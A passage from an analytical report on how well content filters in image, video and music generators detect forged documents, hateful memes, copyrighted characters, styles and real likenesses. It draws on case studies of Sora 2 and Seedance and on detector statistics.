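Zhu and colleagues' rules deal with this by requiring visible evidence. A false record meets their second condition if its fields conflict, its values are impossible, someone has visibly doctored it or it states an intent to deceive. This protects the film studio, but it also lets through a forgery with no mistakes in it. The rules catch the water certificate because its numbers contradict its verdict. If the forger had asked for readings safely below the limits, the picture would contain no visible error and the certificate would be more useful to him. Zhu and colleagues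 published only overall recall, so we can't tell how many of the missed images were forgeries without visible errors.

Unlike a bank clerk, the company knows that its own generator made the document. It only has to decide whether to hand the payslip over, not whether it is genuine. It could refuse all realistic payslips, certificates and identity cards, and a filter could enforce that rule fairly well because the rule depends only on what the picture shows. But the rule would also block requests from film studios, teachers, and designers who want to fill a mock-up with plausible data.

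Requiring a visible mark is a compromise. Zhu and colleagues make an exception for documents with a clear "specimen" or "training" label that keeps them from working as real evidence. But the user can crop out the label or paint over it afterwards.

Memes have a similar problem with timing. Someone can ask for a photograph of a skunk, which no filter should block, and then add the caption on a phone. A meme's meaning can also depend on the post around it, which usually doesn't exist yet when the output filter runs. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo together with the posts they appeared in. They give the example of a meme that looks normal alone but mocks people's health in its original post.

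### Adding the prompt

The prompt is the only context the company always has. When Zhu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 the prompt along with the image, it caught 215 of the 500 harmful images instead of 73, again without flagging any of the harmless ones. The prompt may reveal a purpose that is unclear from the image, or include text that is too small in the image for the detector to read.

The gain would probably be smaller with real fraudsters. The reviewers kept a request only if it specified a clear harmful objective, so the test prompts were unusually frank. Someone who wants a false payslip can list the fields without mentioning the loan, or claim to be making a film. The researchers also didn't run Llama Guard 4 on the prompts alone, so we can't tell whether it combined the prompt and the image or relied mostly on the prompt. If it relied mostly on the prompt, a check before generation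 would have caught the same images with less computation.

More context doesn't always help. Xing and colleagues gave several models, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-4o, the post that accompanied each meme. This often failed to improve the models' judgements and sometimes made them worse, even though the correct label could depend on the post. A prompt is probably easier for a model to use, because it describes the picture directly, while posts are rambling and may have little to do with the picture. Even with the prompt, Llama Guard 4 missed 285 of the 500 images. GPT-5.4 with separate questions missed 46 without the prompt, and nobody has reported its results with one.

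## Copyright filters in Sora 2 and Seedance

Most of the tests described so far used images that researchers had collected. The video generators Sora 2, from OpenAI, and Seedance, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had to apply copyright filters to whatever the public asked for, and film studios complained within days of each launch. Neither company appears to have published error rates for its copyright filters, so the evidence comes from journalists, users and the studios.

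When a protected character gets past a filter, the detector may have failed to recognise it, the company may have left it out of the reference set, or the company's policy may have allowed it. Errors in the detector, reference set or policy can also cause wrong refusals. The cause matters because a better detector won't catch a character that is missing from the reference set.

### Sora 2's first week

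OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation, with an app where users shared short videos in a feed like TikTok's. Videos of famous characters filled the feed at once. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* described videos of Pikachu stealing from a pharmacy, an invented scene from *The Simpsons*, and the cartoon characters Rick and Morty inside the games *Minecraft* and *Breath of the Wild*.

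This was a failure of policy, because OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI*, the studios heard about the rule only a few days before the launch and couldn't opt out all their works in a single request. Disney replied that copyright law did not require it to opt out. Poor recognition probably doesn't explain the failure, since vision-language models recognize nearly every picture of characters this famous.

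OpenAI changed course on 3 or 4 October (accounts differ). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners "more granular control over generation of characters", closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already had for people's faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reported that Sora now seemed to block prompts about *South Park*, although it could produce whole episodes a few days earlier. The following Monday, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large Hollywood studios, still called for "immediate and decisive action".

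The switch meant the filter had to recognize far more characters. Under an opt-out rule, the reference set must include only characters whose owners have objected, whereas a strict opt-in rule requires every protected character except those whose owners have agreed. No company has such a list, and OpenAI had a few days to assemble a reference set. Altman warned that some characters would still get through and that the filters would take several attempts to get right.

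### Errors in both directions

Some characters still got through the new blocks. TheWrap's reporter soon made a video with Godzilla dancing in the background, and another of a flight along a trench like the Death Star's, with TIE fighters from *Star Wars* in pursuit. Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that Rick and Morty were still on the platform.

Sora also began to refuse requests for public-domain characters. When a journalist asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app displayed the message "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content." 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, published eight days after the launch, reported that Sora also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh.

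The table gives the most likely cause of each failure and what outsiders would need to know to be sure.

| What happened | Most likely cause | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Pikachu and SpongeBob filled the feed in the first days | policy | whether any filter was looking for characters |
| Godzilla appeared after the new blocks | reference set or seeing | whether Godzilla was on OpenAI's list |
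| TIE fighters appeared after the new blocks | reference set or policy | whether the rule covered vehicles and settings as well as characters |
| Rick and Morty remained on the platform | seeing or reference set | whether users had made those videos before the blocks |
| Sora refused Dracula, Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh | policy or reference set | whether OpenAI meant to block the versions that are free to use |

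Godzilla is the best candidate for a case where the filter failed to recognize a character. A dancing figure in the background may be small, blurred or partly hidden, and a filter that checks only a sample of frames could miss the clearest ones. But Godzilla belongs to a Japanese studio, Toho, and a list of blocked characters drawn up in a hurry after complaints from Hollywood might have left it out. One successful video isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. TheWrap also didn't report how many attempts failed, so we don't know how often Godzilla got past the filter.

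Each of the three refused characters has an old version that is free to use in the United States and a later one that is still under copyright. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, but Universal's 1931 film, with Bela Lugosi in a cape and evening dress, is under American copyright until the end of 2026. The American copyright in the first Pooh book, published in 1926, expired at the end of 2021, but Disney's Pooh films, which began in 1966, are still protected. The oldest version of Mickey Mouse is the one in *Steamboat Willie*.

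A list of names can't separate these versions. If "Winnie the Pooh" is on it, the filter will block the bear from the 1926 book along with Disney's. An output check could in principle tell them apart, but the generator might draw the later version even when the user didn't ask for it. A request for Dracula with no further details may well produce something close to Lugosi, because so many later pictures copied him. In that case, refusing the request could be justified because of the picture it would produce, even though the request was innocent.

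OpenAI may also have accepted these refusals on purpose. Disney had told it to keep all Disney property out of Sora, and a Disney lawsuit would cost far more than annoying a user who wanted Steamboat Willie, which is in the public domain. The refusal message mentions "similarity", not infringement. Refusing Steamboat Willie looks like a false positive under copyright law, but it is a correct detection if the rule forbids anything resembling a studio's character.

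The number of wrong refusals is unknown. Nearly 300 people replied to a complaint on Reddit, and one of them said Sora flagged 90% of their requests. Without seeing the requests, we can't tell how accurate the filter was, because a perfectly accurate filter would also flag 90% of them if 90% asked for Pikachu.

### Which check acted?

Sora checked both prompts and finished videos, and the refusal message could have come from either check. If the prompt check blocked the Dracula request, Sora never made a video, so we can't tell from the refusal how well a filter recognises Dracula on screen.

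Some hints suggest that the prompt check did most of the blocking. Futurism's *Sora Losers* described the change as a clampdown on text prompts. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 mentions "blocklists" among the things the company had adjusted after testing, and adding names to a blocklist is an obvious emergency measure. But OpenAI could have added a paragraph about copyrighted characters to the policies behind the output check just as quickly.

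404 Media didn't report the delay before a refusal, which would be a useful clue because an output check can act only after the generator has made the video. The system card lists the material that OpenAI checks, including video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene, but never mentions copyright. Outside testers tried to generate sexual, violent, extremist and political videos, among others, and the card's error rates cover six categories of that sort.

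Nobody can repeat these prompts in the app now, because OpenAI closed it about seven months after launch, according to Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026). The investment firm attributes the decision to cost. The app reportedly used $15 million of computing a day and had earned $1.4 million in total. This consumer app is separate from the developer access that the system card had promised.

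### Seedance, from the letters to the agreement

Much the same happened to ByteDance a few months later. In February 2026, someone used its new generator, Seedance 2.0, to make a realistic video of the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting. Disney then sent the first formal complaint, about characters and other recognisable elements from Marvel and *Star Wars*, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026). Warner Bros., Netflix, Paramount and Sony also objected. No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that Sony wanted ByteDance to remove its works from the training data. Unlike a filter, which only changes what reaches the user, this would change what the generator can draw.

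The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) quotes its complaint about "distinctive characters and other copyright-protected elements" in videos that people posted during the first week. The MPA also called the infringement "systemic", meaning that ByteDance had chosen to allow it. By that account, the failure was one of policy, as it was with Sora. ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. This suggests that some safeguards already existed, but ByteDance gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether Seedance had a weak filter for characters or none.

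The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reported that the complaints had delayed the release outside China. Japan had also opened an investigation involving anime characters. The international release began in late March through CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, with new safeguards that included visible and invisible marks identifying a video as AI-generated. These marks can help someone trace a video, but they don't stop the generator from generating videos of Spider-Man.

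The Next Web (2026) reported that testers could still produce figures that evoked a protected character or a real person. It attributed this to unnamed "industry observers" and gave no counts, so the report is weak evidence of how often the filters failed. Some of these figures may have been innocent lookalikes, which a filter should let through.

False alarms also matter because CapCut has so many users. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that it has 736 million monthly users on phones. If 1% of them each made one harmless video a day, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would block about 74,000 of those videos daily.

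ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references (ByteDance, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). This gives the filter more to check. Removing Sony's films from the training data would do little about a user who uploads stills from one of them. But uploads can also help the filter, because a still from a film is a copy of a known image, the easiest kind of target to match.

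On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers AI video and image tools on TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's creative app Dreamina. The MPA's chief executive, Charles Rivkin, said the two sides had worked for several months on "meaningful guardrails" for Seedance and for ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the two sides did not readily share the specifics.

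An agreement like this could help most with the reference set. Studios know what they own, and they have official drawings of their characters from many angles, including characters from unreleased films. They could also tell ByteDance which versions are no longer protected, though they have less reason to volunteer that. The announcement doesn't specify whether the studios will supply any of this, or whether anyone outside the two parties will measure the result.

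### The faces of real people

A fictional character usually has an owner who can give permission, but permission to use a real person's face has to come from that person, and a picture can't show whether they gave it. At launch, OpenAI handled this mainly by restricting what users could put into Sora. It blocked video uploads, restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people, and did not support requests for public figures. The exception was the "cameo", for which users filmed themselves saying three numbers and turning their heads, then chose who could use it.

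Cameos gave OpenAI a record of a person's face and their permission to use it. OpenAI would have had neither for most other people. A vision-language model may recognise Tom Cruise, but no filter will detect that a generated passer-by happens to look exactly like a private individual. Blocking uploads protects private individuals much better than trying to recognise everyone in the finished videos.

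According to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?*, people could attach written instructions to their cameos, such as a request to stay out of videos with political commentary. To enforce these instructions, Sora would have to apply a different policy for each person. Some instructions are easy to check, such as a ban on saying a particular word. Others require a judgement on which two people could easily disagree, such as whether a joke about the price of eggs is political commentary.

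OpenAI published error rates for sexual videos that use someone's likeness. In its tests, the output check stopped 98.4% of these videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. For sexual videos without a likeness, it stopped 96.0% and wrongly blocked 3.8%. A lower threshold can't explain why the check did better on both measures when a likeness was involved, because it would have raised both figures. The rule may be simpler when a real person is involved, with fewer exceptions for art or education, or the test videos may have been easier. Neither result measures how often Sora recognised a public figure in an ordinary scene.

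Users filled Sora's feed with videos of dead celebrities, including Michael Jackson, John F. Kennedy and the painter Bob Ross. They also had Martin Luther King Jr. give speeches against the app's new restrictions. 404 Media thought these videos broke the app's terms, at least in theory, and the dead can't record a cameo. A failure to recognize these people is an unlikely explanation, because the joke depended on everyone knowing who was speaking. OpenAI more likely hadn't applied its rule on public figures to people who had died. That would make this another failure of policy, if it was a failure at all, since people disagree about who should control the image of someone like King, and for how long.

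OpenAI later relaxed its rule on uploads. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone pictured had consented. These videos were subject to stricter filters than cameos were, and the filters were stricter still if the photograph showed a child. OpenAI relies on the user to confirm consent, because the filter checks only visible content, such as nudity.

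Seedance's best-known failure involved voices too. OECD's *Hollywood Outrage Over AI-Generated Video Using Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt's Likenesses* (2026) notes that the fight scene imitated the two actors' voices as well as their faces, without their consent. Checking the transcript would not catch this, because a transcript records only the words. A filter would need to compare the audio with recordings of known actors.

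ByteDance was introducing safeguards by the time Seedance reached CapCut, amid concern about both copyright and likenesses, according to OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026). The August agreement may add little for actors because it concerns film and television properties, and a studio that may own a character doesn't generally own the face of the actor who plays it. ByteDance also made the agreement with the studios' association, not with SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had made its own demand in February.

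### VN.ai's test of 15 models

The startup VN.ai published its first quarterly report on copyright in October 2026. It tested 15 popular image and video models, and every one produced a protected character at least once without being given the character's name. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про, lists Seedance 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana among the models tested and ranks Midjourney 8.1 as the worst offender.

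VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding that every model infringes. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), describes VN as a tool that helps studios and other owners protect their rights, and says VN has given studios and talent agencies forensic reports on how well AI models reproduce their characters. The result may still be right, and it agrees with what Hoag and colleagues found when they used descriptions instead of names, but VN's interest is a reason to want the details behind the finding.

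VN.ai's software measures how closely an output matches the original character. ARCOS Labs credits it with "statistical precision" but gives no error rate. This omission is serious because academic detectors often mistake lookalikes for the real character, and the same mistake here would make every generator look worse. The summary also omits the number of prompts, the list of characters and the similarity score that counted as a match.

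Without the number of prompts, "at least once" is hard to interpret. If a model lets a protected character through with probability q on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, then over n prompts

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, each model has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 500 prompts, and there is about a 91% chance that all 15 will. The headline would be the same whether the models failed on 1% of the prompts or half of them.

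The percentages in the summary measure what VN.ai calls brand safety. A model fails if it puts a famous character into an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when it worked from an uploaded image. The two figures aren't comparable, because an uploaded image can give the model the character's exact design. They also don't show how often either model produced a protected character in a harmless scene, which would still worry an owner who hadn't given permission.

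Nothing in the summary suggests that VN.ai counted wrong refusals. If it didn't, a service that refused every request would rank first, and a filter wouldn't rank lower for blocking Dracula and Steamboat Willie. Adding a few hundred prompts for public-domain characters and deliberate lookalikes would make the ranking much more informative.

The report found that Seedance improved markedly after the studios' letters. The letters went out in February and version 2.5 appeared in July, so the comparison is presumably with an earlier version. This is some evidence that ByteDance's changes worked, but it doesn't show which change was responsible, because new filters, different training data and a new generator could all lower the number of protected characters. The summary gives no figures for before and after.

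### Do any tests cover settings and styles?

The published tests of deployed services concentrate on characters, faces and logos. ARCOS Labs traces its founding to the Ghibli-style pictures of March 2025, which imitated a style, and describes its software as covering characters, other intellectual property and human likenesses. But the results in the summary of VN.ai's report concern characters. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a competitor, CopySight, which scans images and videos for "faces, logos and more" and gives them a "Copy Score". Cheng's own test picture, made with Google's Gemini, was also of a character, a space knight close to the Mandalorian from *Star Wars*.

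The little evidence on settings and styles comes from TheWrap's look at Sora, and it is ambiguous. The trench scene was recognisable partly because of the TIE fighters, which have a fixed design and work much like characters. Without them, the scene is a long grey trench lined with machinery, which could come from many science-fiction films. A filter that let the fighters through probably had no entry for them, but letting an empty trench through might have been correct.

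TheWrap also found videos with *South Park*-style animation and the look of *Grand Theft Auto V* still in the feed after the new blocks. Users may have generated them earlier, so they don't prove that the filter was still letting such videos through. It's also unclear whether the filter should have stopped them, because, as with the Ghibli pictures, neither copyright law nor OpenAI's own rules clearly barred copying a studio's style. Altman had promised owners control over their characters, so a new character in the style of *South Park* may not have broken any of Sora's rules.

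## What separates the easy targets from the hard ones

How often a service blocks something is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. Company logos should be among the easiest targets, because each has a fixed design in one small area, its owner publishes it everywhere, and nobody disputes whether a picture shows the Apple logo. Yet when Hoag and colleagues tested several categories on 14 image generators, the services on average refused logos least often and drew them recognisably most often. The three strictest services refused at most 2% of the logo prompts, while DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than anything else. Some of the companies had probably decided not to block logos, since the services are unlikely to differ that much in their ability to recognise one.

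Tests of detectors are a better guide. Five properties seem to make a target easier to detect:

- A stored reference exists, such as the original photograph or a studio's drawings of a character.
- The cues are local, so a small part of the image is enough to identify the target.
- The target varies little compared with its lookalikes.
- People agree on the label.
- The image alone suffices, without the prompt or the user's purpose.

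In the table, entries with a figure rest on a measurement and entries without one are judgements.

| Target | Stored reference | Local cues | Varies little compared with lookalikes | People agree | Image suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | yes | no | yes: edits changed 2–18 bits of 256, a different picture 120 | yes | yes |
| Famous character | yes | yes | not always: Claude 3.5 flagged at least 36% of deliberate lookalikes | mostly: 0.6–0.8 | yes |
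| Nudity and gore | labelled examples only | yes | in plain cases | yes: 0.85 | mostly |
| Hate | for known symbols | sometimes | no | less: 0.61 | often not |
| Artist's style | yes, but imitations work better: 66% right against 32% | no | not for 20 of 89 artists | on authorship, not on imitation | yes |
| Landmark | yes: about 18 photographs each | yes | yes: 93% right among similar sites | yes | yes |
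| Ordinary street | rarely: 92% of test locations had none within 100 m | sometimes | no | yes, for real streets | not if generated: 40% matched the right block, 34% with the wrong street in the prompt |
| Hateful meme | no | no: picture alone 53% right, caption alone 63%, both 69% | no | partly: 0.68 | usually |
| Forged document or similar tool | no | yes | no | if the flaws are visible | not always: recall 15%, or 43% with the prompt |

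The agreement scores come from different raters and different tests, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

The number of favourable entries in a row doesn't predict how hard the target is to detect. Known images are the easiest, although a perceptual hash describes the layout of the whole picture and uses no local cue. Most detectors miss a false water certificate, although its two contradictory numbers are a local cue. It is also easy to find five properties that fit nine targets when the results are already known, so the properties need testing on evidence that wasn't used to choose them.

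### Separation

A detector will give some harmless images higher scores than some targets. How many depends on the distance between the two groups of scores and on how much the scores vary within each group. The separation combines the two:

d = (mean score of targets − mean score of non-targets) / standard deviation.

Suppose that both groups of scores follow the normal curve with the same spread. If the company sets its threshold to give a false positive rate of f, then

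recall = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is the point that only a share f exceeds. For a false positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. For 0.1%, it is 3.09.

| Separation | Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |

The heights of American men and women have a separation of about 2. Only 1% of women are taller than about 178 cm, but only 37% of men are. Height is still a good clue to sex, since a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time. A detector with the same separation would look impressive if a researcher tested it on pairs of one target and one harmless image, but as a filter with a 1% false positive rate it would miss nearly two-thirds of the targets.

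Under these assumptions, d equals the d′ that Zhang and Wang calculated for claims about where a photographer stood, so it can be calculated from any published pair of recall and false positive rate. The results are rough because real scores, like the distances between PDQ codes, often depart from the normal curve at the extremes, where filter thresholds are set.

### What each property does to the scores

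A stored reference raises the scores of true copies without changing other scores. A trimmed copy that differs from its original by 18 bits is nearly 14 standard deviations closer to it than the average unrelated picture is. The company can therefore set a strict threshold and still catch nearly all lightly edited copies.

A target that takes many forms has widely spread scores, and lookalikes raise the average score of the harmless images. The separation therefore depends on which harmless images are in the test. Majumdar and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.5 under the same policy give a separation of about 2.6 on random Bluesky posts and 1.4 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged.

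Whether local cues help depends on how the detector combines the parts of an image. Suppose it divides each picture into 16 patches and scores them separately, and the scores of harmless patches are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mario's cap raises the score of one patch by 4. If the detector averages all the patches, the cap raises the average by 4/16, or 0.25, which is one standard deviation of the average, and recall at a 1% false positive rate is 9%. If the detector keeps only the highest patch score, recall at the same false positive rate is about 78%.

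A style does the reverse. If it raises every patch by 0.5, averaging gives a separation of 2 and a recall of 37%, while keeping the highest score gives a recall of about 5%. A diffuse target can therefore be as detectable as a local one, provided that the detector adds up many cues and the cues are independent. In paintings they seldom are, because a painter who uses soft colours in the sky usually uses them in the water too. For n patches that each rise by δ, and whose scores have a correlation of ρ with one another,

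separation = nδ / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With 16 patches, a rise of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.25, the separation is 0.92 instead of 2. Adding more patches would hardly help, since at that correlation the separation cannot exceed 1.

Disagreement about labels limits even a perfect detector's measured score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images break a company's written rule and the detector flags exactly those 100. An outside rater who applies a different standard considers 10 of those images acceptable and objects to 45 of the other 900. By this rater's labels, there are 135 violations and the detector caught 90 of them, so its measured recall is 67%.

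Some targets are hard to detect because harmless images can be identical to them. A filter that scores only the image gives a payslip made for fraud the same score as the same payslip made for a film, so their separation is zero. To catch 95% of such forgeries, the filter would have to block 95% of the props.

More context can restore some of the separation. When Zhu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 the prompt as well as the image, the rise in recall was equivalent to raising separation by about 0.9, assuming the false positive rate stayed the same. On the same assumption, splitting the policy into separate questions raised GPT-5.4's separation by about 1.0. Low separation therefore depends partly on the detector and the question it has to answer.

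### The same detector on characters and styles

Most comparisons between targets also vary the detector, the test images and the false positive rate. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a fair comparison. It studied unlearning, which means removing a concept from a generator after training, and needed a detector to check whether the concept was gone.

Their detector is a vision-language model that takes three reference pictures of the concept, lists the features that identify it, and compares a new picture with the references feature by feature. They tested two models on five cartoon characters, including Mickey Mouse and Winnie the Pooh, and on generated pictures in five artistic styles, including Impressionism and Surrealism. The last two columns are calculated from their average rates.

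| Target | Model | Recall | False positive rate | Separation | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | InternVL2.5 | 83.2% | 1.5% | 3.1 | 79% |
| Characters | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.1% | 0.5% | 3.6 | 90% |
| Styles | InternVL2.5 | 82.5% | 4.7% | 2.6 | 61% |
| Styles | Qwen2.5-VL | 76.1% | 9.9% | 2.0 | 37% |

Characters were easier than styles for both models to detect. InternVL2.5 had almost the same recall for both, so recall alone would have hidden the difference, but it raised about three times as many false alarms on styles.

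Characters were easier to detect than styles on average, but the two groups overlap. With InternVL2.5, the separation was about 3.6 for Renaissance art and 2.5 for Winnie the Pooh. Renaissance paintings look very different from the other four styles in the test, which all come from later centuries. The test covered broad movements and periods, but a filter for living artists would have to distinguish painters within one movement, as in telling Monet from Sisley. The gap between characters and individual artists is therefore probably larger than the gap between characters and styles in the table.

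### Styles that are easy to see

In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that styles are not inherently hard to detect. They used the photo editor Fotor to convert each of 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, into 60 styles. This produced 24,000 pictures, each labeled by object and style. They then trained one classifier to identify objects and another to identify styles.

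The style classifier correctly classified 99.9% of the test pictures. The same type of network, trained on WikiArt, correctly classified 85.4% of real paintings. The difference was larger for generated images. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own pictures and asked it for the 60 styles, the classifier recognised 98.8% of the results. The same test with WikiArt gave 41.2%, or 56.7% with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Some of those errors may have occurred because the generator failed to reproduce the WikiArt styles, not because the detector missed them.

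Zhang and colleagues don't report the object classifier's accuracy on its own test set, but their unlearning results give an indication of it. After one method removed a style from the generator, the object classifier identified the right object in 98.9% of the new pictures. After another method removed an object, the style classifier identified the right style in 99.6%. The comparison is inexact because damage to the generator could lower either figure, but styles were evidently no harder to identify than objects in this collection.

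A Fotor style's cues are as diffuse as a painter's, since the editor changes colour and texture across the whole picture. But Fotor's "Van Gogh" changes every photograph in much the same way, whereas van Gogh's own paintings vary widely. Every photograph also appears in every style, so the classifier can't confuse subject with style. The styles are well separated because each one varies little and shares no traits with the others.

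Diffuse cues alone therefore don't make a target hard to detect. Painters are hard because their own work varies a great deal and overlaps with other painters' work. A company might more easily detect a popular style that its generator always draws in the same way. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that a reference set of imitations roughly doubled CSD's accuracy.

### How often the training data shows a concept

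Some targets are hard because they were rare in the detector's training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) for 4,029 concepts from standard tests, including birds, foods, scenes and actions. They used ten CLIP-type recognition models and 24 image generators.

To count how often a concept appeared in the training data, the researchers searched the captions for its name and ran an automatic tagger over the images. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both, because captions often describe their images poorly. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the image and caption had no concept in common.

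Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n.

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore brings the same gain. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, the next 10 points would take 9,000 more pictures and the 10 points after that another 90,000. There aren't enough pictures of an obscure webcomic hero to reach the accuracy possible for Mario. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare compared with the size of the collections, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them.

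Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequent concepts do better only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. From a collection of 200 million training images, they removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy was lower overall, but it still rose with frequency in the same way. The pattern also held for models trained entirely on generated images and captions.

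The researchers then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 especially rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard test of more common concepts. The gap was smaller for larger models, so increasing model size may partly close it.

A link between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that frequency is the cause, because rare concepts may also be harder to tell apart. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) provides better evidence because it changed how often rare concepts appeared during training. When they appeared more often, the model recognised them better and recognised common ones almost as well as before. Some common classes still scored low, so frequency isn't the only factor.

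Concepts are also easier to detect when their examples look alike. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) contrasts colours with relations in time. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, and a black shoe has roughly the same colour as a black horse. The moments before a game and before an exam have almost nothing visible in common, so more captions containing "before" would teach a model little. Forged records also vary in appearance, and a false payslip shares few visible features with a false water certificate. The web has many pictures of certificates, but few would be captioned as false.

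Frequency also seems to matter for emotions, a diffuse target outside art. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised an emotion better if its name was more common in books, both English and Chinese. Word counts in books are only a rough guide to what a model saw in training, and emotions with common names may also have the plainest expressions.

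Newer models haven't removed the problem. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models that match images with text, as CLIP does, on 30,752 images of unusual concepts. They set each model's threshold so that only about 5% of unrelated pictures would match any of 553 phrases, then measured how often the model matched an image to its own phrase. This share, the recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. The 2025 models averaged 72.5%, slightly below the 2024 models' 74.6%.

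Some of the misses may be labeling errors, because many images came from web searches and the researchers used the search term as the label. They also removed images that resembled common things, which made the set harder. None of the 37 models tested was a conversational model like GPT-5.4, so the results apply mainly to filters that compare embeddings.

Luo and colleagues' threshold also shows why a long list of targets is harder than a short one. A filter for one character with a separation of 4 has a recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the filter looks for 1,000 characters, each with the same separation and with independent false alarms. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each character may cause only about a thousandth of that 1%. The threshold then has to rise from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations, which reduces recall for each character to about 40%.

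### A test on music

Music generators raise the same questions as image generators, but the five properties did not come from studying them, so music can help test whether the properties matter. If they do, an exact recording should be easy to identify, because it has a stored reference and other recordings rarely resemble it closely. A cover version should be harder, because the singer, key and speed can all change while the melody and harmony mostly stay the same, much as Mario keeps his cap and moustache in a new pose. A musician's style should be the hardest to detect.

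Programs use audio fingerprints to identify recordings. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* describes these fingerprints as distinctive representations of short segments, which the program matches against a database. In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) compared fingerprinting programs with ones that look for versions of the same song. The table gives the share of ten-second clips for which the right recording came first among about 116,000 tracks. NMFP is a fingerprinting model, and Fish is the researchers' own model for finding versions.

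| Clip | NMFP | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.4% | 83.7% |
| Edited, for example in pitch or speed | 48.8% | 74.4% |
| Edited, then played and recorded in a noisy room (simulated) | 47.2% | 53.6% |

The edits were severe, shifting pitch by up to an octave and changing speed to between half and double the original. About a quarter of the edited clips kept their original pitch and speed, so NMFP probably identified only about a third of the others. Audio copy detectors, like those for images, work very well until an edit changes the features they measure.

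For cover versions, live takes and remixes, the researchers searched with whole tracks and scored the results by mean average precision, which is 1 if every other version of the song ranks above every unrelated track. The best models for matching versions scored 0.69 on one collection and 0.81 on another, while NMFP scored 0.01 on both. Version models are trained to discard the details of a recording that a fingerprint depends on. SSCD, the copy detector for images, had much the same strengths and weaknesses as NMFP.

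Two smaller studies of live music support this. *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass* (2026) trained a network to name 1,000 tracks. The network identified every clean clip, 91.0% of noisy ones and 89.2% of radio edits, but only 28.3% of live versions. *Automatic Live Music Song Identification Using Multi-level Deep Sequence Similarity Learning* (2025) used a method designed for cover songs and found the right studio version for 87.4% of live tracks. The choice of method clearly matters a great deal, although the gap isn't an exact measure of the cover-song method's benefit because the studies used different collections.

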